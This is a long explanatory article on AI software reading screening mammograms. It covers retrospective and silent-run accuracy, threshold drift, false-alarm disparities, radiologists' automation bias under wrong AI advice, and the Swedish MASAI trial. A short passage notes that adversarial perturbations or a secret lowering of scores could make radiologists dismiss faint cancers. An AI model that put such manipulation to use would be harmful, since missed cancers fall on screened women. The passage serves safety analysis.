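Mia's threshold had failed on stored mammograms in Aberdeen. Kelly and colleagues met a similar problem on live cases when they ran Google's AI reader in London in the winter of 2023–24. They had first tested it on older mammograms from 115,973 women, in one of the fullest comparisons yet of errors by software and human readers on the same women.

### Old mammograms with known outcomes

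Five NHS screening services each supplied data on 25,000 women aged 50 to 70, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016, and 115,973 women remained after exclusions. The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, which covers the next three-yearly screen and allows for late appointments. They chose an operating point for each service beforehand, using images from other women.

| | AI reader | First human reader |
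|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Both sensitivities look poor because the study also counts cancers found after the original screen. Of the 2,001 cancers, the programme found 876 at the original screen and 789 at the next one, and the other 336 were interval cancers. A reader who flagged only the 876 cancers found at the original screen would have a sensitivity of 43.8%, almost the same as the first reader's.

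The AI reader reached its 54.1% by flagging a different mix of cancers. It flagged about 800 of the 876 screen-detected cancers, missing about 76 that human readers had caught. It also flagged about 282 of the 1,125 cancers diagnosed later. Recalling 6.5% of women at random would have caught about 73 of those 1,125.

Compared with the first reader, the software flagged about 208 more cancers and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, roughly five for each extra cancer. The screening programme recalled about four women without cancer for every woman with it, so that ratio isn't unreasonable. But this comparison assumes that recalling the women with the extra cancers would have led to a diagnosis. Some of the cancers found three years later were probably too small to find at the first screen, or not yet there.

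The location of the software's marks gives some idea of how often it had found the cancer itself. Among the next-round cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 85.7% and the precise lesion in 53.1%, slightly less often than for interval cancers. The test for "precise" was lenient, because the overlap between the software's box and the true box only had to exceed 10% of the total area the two covered. Two boxes of equal size meet that threshold if they share about 18% of their area. A radiologist then checked the borderline cases.

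At the two services where staff had marked the cancers' positions, the AI reader's sensitivity was 61% by case and 55% by lesion. The original readers had not marked suspicious areas digitally, so there is no human figure to compare with the 55%. Some of the readers' correct recalls may also have been for the wrong spot.

Google made the software, and its researchers co-wrote the paper with NHS and university staff. They set the main comparison and the margin in advance, but did not analyse the data blind.

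### First screens, later screens and invasive cancers

The AI reader's extra false alarms all came from women who had been screened before. At first screens, it recalled 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader. The overall figures imply that at later screens it recalled about 6.4%, compared with 4.5% for the human reader. The most likely reason is that only the human readers had the women's earlier images for comparison.

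The paper's abstract reports that the software made 39.3% fewer recalls and detected 8.8% more cancers than a single reader among women attending for the first time. Arbitration had already reduced the human recall rate at first screens to 8.5%, so the reduction in women actually recalled would be smaller. The rise in detection, from 9.19 to 10.0 cancers per 1,000, could be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues found no sign that the AI reader was finding mostly harmless disease, which is one worry about sensitive software. Its sensitivity for invasive cancers was 54%, compared with 43% for the first reader and 46% for the decision after arbitration. Its advantage was smaller for low-grade and intermediate-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, at 53% against 47%.

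The software did especially well on cancers of 20 to 30 mm. But the sizes came from surgery and assessment records, so a cancer found at the next screening round may have been much smaller on the mammogram the software read.

### Why two readers miss the same cancers

Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. Together, the first reader and the AI found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two human readers had found. Of these cancers, 93% of the 231 and 88% of the 40 were high-risk.

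Nearly all of the 231 cancers must be interval or next-round cases, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if the human readers' decisions led to further tests. Kelly and colleagues also counted a cancer as found once it reached arbitration or assessment, although their simulation could not show what arbiters would have decided.

A second reader adds less if both readers miss the same cancers. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the first reader flags 50 of them.

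| Second reader | Flags alone | The pair flags | Correlation between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated to the first reader's | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| Another person | 50 | 55 | 0.8 |
| AI reader with different weaknesses | 45 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Exact copy of the first reader | 50 | 50 | 1 |

In the second row, 40 cancers are obvious to any person, 40 are invisible to people, and 20 are subtle. Each person catches half of the subtle ones, independently of the other, so two people catch 15 of the 20 and flag 55 cancers in total. Adding the second person makes no difference for the other 80 cancers, because both people catch the obvious ones and both miss the invisible ones.

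The AI reader in the third row flags 35 of the obvious cancers, none of the subtle ones, and 10 that people can't see. It performs worse than a person on its own, but it is the better second reader because it finds cancers that people miss.

The general formula for the share of cancers that both readers miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares each reader misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, only the first term remains. If two people each miss half and r is 0.8, they both miss 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 45%.

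*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports on 454 cancers in the second breast of women already treated for cancer in the first. Radiologists reading mammograms found 243, an AI system found 271, and both missed the same 145. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 85, and together they would have found 81% of the cancers instead of 68%. The correlation between their misses works out to 0.54. These women were under surveillance after cancer, often with ultrasound as well, so the figures may not apply to ordinary screening.

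The simulation by Kelly and colleagues may overstate the AI's advantage over a human second reader. At most of the services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which probably led the two to miss more of the same cancers. A second reader who couldn't see that decision might have caught more of the cancers the first reader missed.

In the simulation, human readings fell by 46.4%, but arbitrations rose by 60.3%. Kelly and colleagues assumed that each arbitration takes as much staff time as five ordinary readings, which reduces the overall saving in staff time to 32.1%.

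### What arbitration did to the extra cancers

Warren and colleagues tested the missing step by having readers arbitrate the cases from two of the five services. The table shows the share of all cancers within 39 months that each pair flagged before arbitration and the share still flagged afterwards.

| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% |
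| One human reader and the AI | 65.4% | 49.2% |

The AI pair's advantage shrank from almost ten percentage points to 1.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Its share of interval cancers fell from 32.4% to 8.8%. Replacing the second reader therefore saved work without clearly finding more cancers. The 231 extra cancers in the simulation are best read as an upper limit.

The arbiters overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93. In 36 of these cases the software had marked only the wrong place, so the arbiters had good reason to dismiss those marks. In 24 it had marked only the cancer. In most of the others it had marked both the cancer and something harmless.

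The arbiters dismissed 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. Had they not done so, the AI arm would have recalled far too many healthy women. But they also dismissed most of the early detections, and they had little to help them tell the two apart because the software showed boxes without scores. Of 21 readers who answered a survey, 12 said the software was unreliable because it overcalled calcifications, and 12 said it was unreliable on cases with earlier images.

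### A silent run at 12 sites

Silent deployment means running an AI reader on live cases without letting its output affect care. Kelly and colleagues did this at two of the five services, covering 12 sites, for about eight weeks. The software typically finished reading a mammogram 18 minutes after screening, and the first human reading came two days later. The study included 9,266 of 10,878 cases and excluded the rest for reasons such as implants or missing views.

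The AI reader was fast enough, but at its initial threshold it flagged far more women than the researchers had intended. They noticed this after about two weeks and raised the threshold at both services.

| | AI reader's recall rate | First human reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
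| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

They had aimed to keep the software's rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met this target, but service 2 was still more than five points above. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the old mammograms judged with equally short follow-up, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

The newer X-ray machines are a plausible cause. In the old mammograms, the AI reader recalled 10.9% of 4,692 women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of 77,840 women imaged on an older Hologic model. The services had introduced more of the newer machines by 2023, and the software's initial recall rate there was close to 10.9%.

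But the evidence is weaker in London than in Aberdeen, where recall rates jumped on a different date for each machine as its software changed. The images used to set the threshold in London were up to eight years older than the live ones, and several things had changed in between. Kelly and colleagues also mention differences in the women's cancer rates. Human readers had become more specific too, which would widen the gap between them and the software without affecting the software's own rate.

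Two weeks of cases were enough to reveal a shift this large. Service 1 had about 465 cases a week in the second period. A smaller rise in the recall rate, from 6% to 7%, would mean about 33 flags a week instead of 28, a difference well within ordinary random variation.

A short run of cases can also be unrepresentative. In the Swedish simulation, Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using only women aged 40 to 49, then applied them to women of all ages. False positives rose by 130% to 232%, depending on the AI system. Few clinics would set thresholds from a single age group, but two weeks of appointments could easily include too many women of one age or from one neighbourhood.

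In Aberdeen, Mia's supplier recommended recalibration before the GEMINI study, but de Vries and colleagues had to reuse the old thresholds because of time and governance constraints. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test at the same site. This modest rise may have been due to chance or to another change in the machines' software.

### Flags that nobody followed up

Kelly and colleagues did not design the London run to measure accuracy. It included only 73 cancers, 23 of them at service 1, where one missed cancer would change sensitivity by more than four percentage points.

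A larger run would still have had verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive diagnosis. In London, only the human readers' decisions led to more imaging or a biopsy. If the software alone flagged a woman who had cancer, the study counted the flag as a false alarm.

At the rates seen in the older mammograms, roughly 90 of the 9,266 women would be diagnosed with an interval or next-round cancer, and the AI reader would have flagged roughly 22 of them. It flagged about 940 women in all, so reclassifying those 22 would hardly change its specificity.

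Whether the AI reader or the human readers appear more sensitive can depend on which women the clinics recall, even when the mammograms and readings are the same. Suppose the AI reader flagged 67 of the 73 known cancers. Its sensitivity would be 92%, against 100% for the human readers as a group, who found all 73 by definition. If the clinics had also recalled everyone the software flagged and found 22 more cancers, the software would have flagged 89 of 95 (94%) and the human readers 73 of 95 (77%).

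The 39-month follow-up of the older mammograms removes much of this bias, because most cancers large enough to matter should have appeared by then. Some bias remains, because a slow-growing cancer could still be undiagnosed, and a flag on a healthy-looking breast could be counted as correct if a tumour began there later. The group also left out most women who had no later screen, who may differ from women who attend regularly.

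A silent evaluation in South Birmingham shows how incomplete the results are without such follow-up. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran Mia alongside ordinary double reading for eight months, as reported in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*.

| | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers and Mia both recommended recall | 146 | 146 | 58 |
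| Only the human readers did | 270 | 270 | 20 |
| Apparently only Mia did | 604 | 6 | 2 |

Mia missed 20 of the 78 cancers (26%) that the human readers found. Google's system missed 9% of such cancers in the older mammograms, though the difference could be due to the threshold or the machines as much as the product. Of the women recalled by human readers, 40% had cancer when Mia agreed with the recall and 7% when it disagreed. An arbiter could use that information, but cancelling the recalls Mia disagreed with would have left 20 women with undiagnosed cancer.

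The last row is a poor measure of Mia's ability to find cancers that people miss. After a review, the service recalled only six of the 604 women, and the abstract gives no later outcomes for the other 598.

In Aberdeen, human arbiters went further and reviewed all 1,345 women whom only Mia had flagged. They recalled 55, of whom 11 (one in five) had cancer. Arbiters had already cleared four of those 11 once, so Mia's flag probably changed the outcome. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews with a recorded time took 30 seconds or less. Reviewing every flag reduces verification bias but doesn't eliminate it, because people still choose which flagged women get further tests. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have interval cancer results for the women who were not recalled.

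### Which women get the false alarms

An overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of women. At Duke University, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran an FDA-approved system on three-dimensional mammograms from women whose screens had been negative, so any suspicious score was a false alarm. Their study, *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, included 4,855 women, according to RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms*.

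According to Imaging Technology News (2024), the odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. If 10% of White women had a false alarm, about 14% of Black women and 7% of Asian women would have one. Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads* adds that false alarms were more common in women aged 71 to 80 and in women with extremely dense breasts, and less common in women in their forties.

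The study selected screens that radiologists had read as negative, so it cannot show whether radiologists' false alarms follow the same pattern. Their false alarms do seem to follow it for breast density. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists recalled 13.6% of women with non-dense breasts and 22.2% of those with the next-to-highest density, while an AI system recalled 4.0% and 6.5% of the same groups. The radiologists raised many more false alarms, but both recall rates were about 60% higher in the denser group.

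The reason for the differences by race is less clear. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested another model and found that race and age no longer predicted false positives after adjusting for other factors, while high density still did. This suggests the cause may be something visible in the breast that is more common in some groups. If the difficulty is dense tissue, adding more images from Black women to the training data may not help.

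Earlier treatment may be another factor. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women with previous breast surgery or a small metal clip left after a biopsy. Among women with only a clip and no cancer, the software gave an elevated score to about 6% of White women and 10% of the others. In both groups, women with false alarms were about four years older on average than those without.

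Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences by ethnicity, age or deprivation in Britain. Their software gave Asian women scores that were somewhat too high, mostly at thresholds outside the range they used, whereas the Duke study found fewer false alarms in Asian women. "Asian" may well describe different populations in Britain and the United States.

The British study also had too few cancers in some groups to give a firm answer; for example, only 21 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer. The researchers estimate that a firm answer would require 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

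### Which cancers each reader misses

Human readers also disagree about real cancers. In another abstract in the British Society of Breast Radiology collection, Kimura, Hobson and colleagues reviewed 132 cancers found in Swindon over five years that only one of two readers had flagged. Three-quarters were invasive. These appeared mostly as blurred masses or distortions, and the visible abnormalities averaged less than 13 mm. The non-invasive cancers appeared mainly as calcification.

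The cancers that AI readers miss seem to be those that radiologists consider only mildly suspicious. Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, examined 295 cancers that German readers had recalled. An older version of Transpara gave no score to 17 of them. Readers had put 15 of those 17 in their lowest category of suspicion, compared with about half of the cancers that the software did score. Calcifications were present in 12 of the 17 but also in more than half of the rest, so there is little sign that the software is especially likely to miss cancers with calcifications.

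In a small study by van Winkel and colleagues, 14 radiologists reviewed cancers on which the Lunit software and earlier readers had disagreed. They rated the cancers that people had missed "very visible" in 26% of judgements, compared with 17% for those the software had missed. The difference may be due to chance, but it fits the idea that some human misses are lapses of attention. Software should be good at catching those because it doesn't get tired. But lapses of attention can't explain most interval cancers, because many show no clear sign even in hindsight.

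*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a review of 46 interval cancers that followed a negative three-dimensional mammogram. Radiologists judged that eight were plain misses, ten had shown a significant but minimal sign, and nineteen had shown nothing. An AI system marked the right place in 16 of the 46 (35%), and RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025) reports a similar share from a separate study. In another 11 cases, the AI marked only a wrong place, so without checking the location, the review would have credited it with 27 cancers (59%).

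The software rarely gives a very low score to a cancer that radiologists detect at screening. In Norway, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found 1.8% of screen-detected cancers among the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. The 10% with the highest scores contained 93% of screen-detected cancers, but only 38% of interval cancers.

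## Radiologists given wrong AI advice

Screening programmes that use an AI reader usually keep a radiologist in place, partly to catch the software's mistakes. During the silent run in London, the human readers never saw the software's output, so it could not influence them. When readers do see the output, they can catch a mistake only if they trust the image over the software.

### Wrong suggestions on 12 mammograms

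Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the effect of wrong AI advice on 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale where 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 means probably harmless, and 4 and 5 mean suspicious.

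For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the system was fake. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
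| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists got two or three of the 12 right, and the very experienced ones got five or six. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital could not tell from those cases alone which of its radiologists could spot a wrong suggestion.

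The two columns describe different mammograms, so the gap between them doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without any suggestion. A wrong category also doesn't always change the decision, since a radiologist who chooses 2 instead of 1 still won't recall the woman for more tests.

### How a suggestion changes a reading

One likely mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from a figure they have been given and adjust it too little. Anchoring can affect BI-RADS scores because choosing between neighbouring categories takes judgement. A radiologist who is unsure whether to assign a 3 or a 4 can choose the one the AI suggested without feeling that she has ignored the image.

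But people also give up opinions they have already formed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment in Milan led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with advice from a real model. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the model's recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When the advice came after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match the altered recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

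Trust in the AI explains some of this. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when trainee radiologists changed their confidence in a reading but kept the category, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists three causes of automation bias: believing the system is better than oneself, overlooking signs of error, and preferring mental shortcuts.

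It is reasonable to trust software that is nearly always right, just as it is to trust a good colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

The software can also change where a radiologist looks. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms (figures from Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software's marks are right, but leaves less attention for a cancer the software has not marked.

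### False alarms and unmarked cancers

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, such as accepting a false alarm, from errors of omission, such as overlooking a cancer because the software did not mark it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured both on chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Unlike Dratsch's group, they also had the same radiologists read the same images without AI.

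Six radiologists read 90 X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. The sham AI labeled four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who partly saw through the deception.

| What the radiologists were shown or told | Missed, of the cancers called normal | False alarms, on the healthy X-rays called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
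| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result will stay in the file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result will be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result will stay, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

False positives and missed cancers both rose sharply when the AI advice was wrong. The healthy X-rays must have been difficult, since radiologists without AI wanted to follow up half of them. The missed cancers show the effect of wrong advice more clearly, because radiologists found almost all of those cancers without AI, although the figures come from only 20 readings per condition.

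A newer experiment used the Lunit software's own mistakes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

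On the 14 false alarms, however, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the software had flagged. A mark with a low score may reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers recalled unaided, but only two recalled when they saw the software's marks, scored at 35 and 10 out of 100.

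Both results are shifts toward fewer recalls. Everyone read without AI first, so a general reluctance to recall in the second round could explain part of each shift.

The eye-tracking results are weaker evidence than the loss of sensitivity. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of about one fixation over 25 seconds. Such a small change does not easily account for a near-halving of sensitivity, although *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to reduced search. Readers may often have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless.

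Even with double reading, radiologists missed more cancers with AI than without it in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). The study used mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each examination, first without AI and later with it, and a consensus discussion settled any that either had flagged. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124.

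The radiologists had moved towards the software's operating point, a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. Both readers had seen the same output, so the second could not make up for the cancers the first missed.

Experience seems to protect readers better against AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. The experienced readers in Nottingham also dismissed false alarms, but they missed many of the cancers that the software had missed.

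### Laboratory readers and real patients

These readers had no patients to worry about and saw far more AI errors than they would in a clinic. Sánchez raises this objection about the sham suggestions, 30% of which were wrong in the main set, and concludes that the experiment shows readers are susceptible to wrong AI advice but doesn't measure how large the effect is in routine screening.

Test conditions change how radiologists read. When staff first read the Swedish mammograms in routine screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. In the experiment, different radiologists read them without AI, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. These radiologists also had no patient information, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that they gradually sensed how many cancers the set contained.

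Rarer AI errors would do less total harm, but radiologists might not be any better at catching each one, because they would have less reason to expect it. A pathology trial had a more realistic AI error rate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%).

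In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. The pathologist had already been wrong unaided in 81 of the 93, and switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12. Over the same trial, 477 wrong diagnoses became correct, so on balance the AI helped.

But there were only 12 harmful changes mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. When it was wrong, at most 39 diagnoses could have been correct beforehand, counting those 12 and the 27 that did not match the AI's mistake. The AI's mistakes therefore overturned at least 31% of correct diagnoses, which is close to the Milan rate. The numbers are small and the task is different, but they give no sign that experts resist wrong advice much better when the AI has a realistic error rate.

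Time pressure also differs between laboratories and clinics. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI output led participants to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that share but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

In real screening, radiologists resisted the software's flags, perhaps too much. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of nearly 55,000 women in which the Lunit software read mammograms alongside two radiologists. The consensus panel recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

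The panel probably recalled the women with the software's most convincing flags, so the 22% does not apply to the women it did not recall. Still, the result fits the arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, in which readers dismissed many of the software's correct flags as well as its false alarms. The risk of accepting false alarms seems modest where a panel reviews them.

Those data are much less informative about errors of omission, because a cancer that neither the software nor the radiologists flag is found only later. The interval cancers in the Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening are a better test of the overall effect. For now, the laboratory percentages are poor estimates of what happens in clinics, but the direction of the effect is credible, because both sham and real AI led radiologists to miss cancers they could find unaided.

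Long use of AI could also make the problem worse than short experiments suggest. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who examined the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared only the three months before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. If the finding holds for mammography, radiologists would become less able to compensate when the software fails.

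### Changing how the advice appears

Many proposals begin by asking radiologists to read the images before seeing the AI's advice. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the protection against anchoring that requires the fewest resources. But his own group found that radiologists were misled almost as often when they saw the advice second as when they saw it first.

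A first reading would protect more if the software could only flag extra cases, as in the GEMINI study, and not overrule the radiologist's decision. The radiologist's suspicion would then stand despite a falsely low score, but the clinic would save no reading time and have more cases to review.

Explanations may help too. When the Milan researchers added heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the model, the two rates fell from 36.1% to 17.8% and from 33.9% to 17.2%. However, the radiologists had already seen the same mammograms twice before they read them with heatmaps. If the researchers altered only the category, the heatmap could also have contradicted it, a clue that a genuine AI error might not provide. Users of Dratsch's sham system still followed wrong suggestions, even though it also had a heatmap.

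In the chest X-ray experiment, putting boxes around suspicious areas reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the missed cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on images without boxes. The box condition also came last, so practice could partly explain the drop.

Telling radiologists that the AI result would be deleted slightly reduced false alarms. The researchers think radiologists feel safer agreeing with a result that stays on record. But a hospital that deletes the results cannot later find out where the software fails, so Pesapane wants radiologists to record every disagreement.

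Dratsch suggested showing how confident the software is, RSNA reports. Another approach uses that confidence to decide who reads the mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which the AI made the recall decision alone when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. This keeps confident wrong answers from swaying radiologists, but only because no radiologist reads those cases. It would offer little protection against an adversarial perturbation, since the models in the Harvard and MIT experiments gave wrong answers about altered images with very high confidence.

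Suppliers could also lower the threshold so that the software leaves fewer cancers unmarked. The Nottingham researchers favour reducing misses because readers can dismiss false alarms, but warn against adding marks. AuntMinnie reports that readers took 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

Doctors with general training in AI can still be misled by its wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

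### Why the error rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the software's error rate by the radiologist's, as a simple safety calculation does, underestimates the share of cancers that both would miss. This is true even if they read separately, because readers tend to miss the same cancers. If the software misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%, more than the calculated 2% would be missed by both.

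Seeing the software's wrong output can lead radiologists to make more errors. Of the cancers that the software missed in Nottingham, the typical reader missed 29% unaided and 61% with AI. At those rates, 2.9% of cancers in the example would be missed by both the software and an unaided reader, and 6.1% by both the software and a reader using it.

Simulations that combine the software's output with stored human readings usually leave out this influence. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) modelled it when they compared ways of adding AI to screening in Australia.

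An adversarial perturbation or a change of equipment can make the software miss cancers that radiologists would normally find easily. These errors are unrelated to the radiologist's own weaknesses until she sees the software's output. She then seems more likely to defer to it when the cancer is less obvious. In the Swedish double-reading experiment, the first readers dropped 64 of 215 suspicions they had rated 3, but only 2 of 106 they had rated 4 or 5. An attacker who secretly lowered the software's scores would therefore be more likely to make a radiologist dismiss a faint distortion than a large spiky mass.

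If a software upgrade lowered every score, the AI would stop marking some cancers, the kind of error that radiologists seem worst at catching. The clinic would also see fewer false alarms. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI performance may overlook a change after a software update. She recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of local mammograms.

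Such a test matters more when radiologists can see the software's output as they read. In Aberdeen, Mia's recall rate tripled while the human recall rate stayed roughly steady, which helped show that the upgrade, not a change in the women screened, had caused the increase. If the radiologists had been reading with Mia's advice, their recall rate might have risen too, and the clinic would not have had that comparison.

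## The Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, examined whether a screening programme that uses AI leaves more cancers undetected overall, which experiments with wrong AI advice can't show. The trial enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

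### How the trial worked

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on the first 80,033 women. After a radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The radiologists knew the assignment, but the women and the radiographers didn't. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations they would read.

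In the AI group, version 1.7 of Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without the software's marks and then with them. They were instructed to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made every recall decision and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

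The interim report shows how cancers found at screening were spread across the scores.

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The software failed to score the examinations of another 306 women, who had standard reading. It may have given low scores to more cancers than the first row shows, because only one radiologist read the examinations in that row, without marks, and may have missed some cancers.

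The supplier had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would score 10, but only 7.2% did in Sweden. The same version of the software gave that score to 10.1% of the Norwegian examinations that Larsen and colleagues studied. Differences in the women screened or the mammography machines could explain the gap.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on examinations where cancer was unlikely and to miss fewer cancers where it was likely. The design deliberately uses the same tendency that causes automation bias. The risk is that when a cancer receives a low score, only one radiologist reads the examination, and that radiologist already believes cancer is unlikely.

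### Why the trial counted interval cancers

A programme can detect more cancers without helping many women, for example by finding tumours that the next screen would have caught in time. Interval cancers have a worse prognosis on average, so if their number falls, screening is probably finding cancers that matter. A fall in deaths would be better evidence but takes much longer to measure. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for breast cancer mortality.

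Counting interval cancers also avoids much of the verification bias that affected the silent run in London. A woman with an interval cancer gets a diagnosis whether or not anyone flagged her mammogram, so researchers can count these cancers the same way in both groups.

Better reading cannot eliminate interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, examined 119 Swiss interval cancers. Radiologists who reviewed the screening images found no visible abnormality in 82 cases (69%). Readers who caught every visible sign would therefore have detected only about a third of these cancers at screening.

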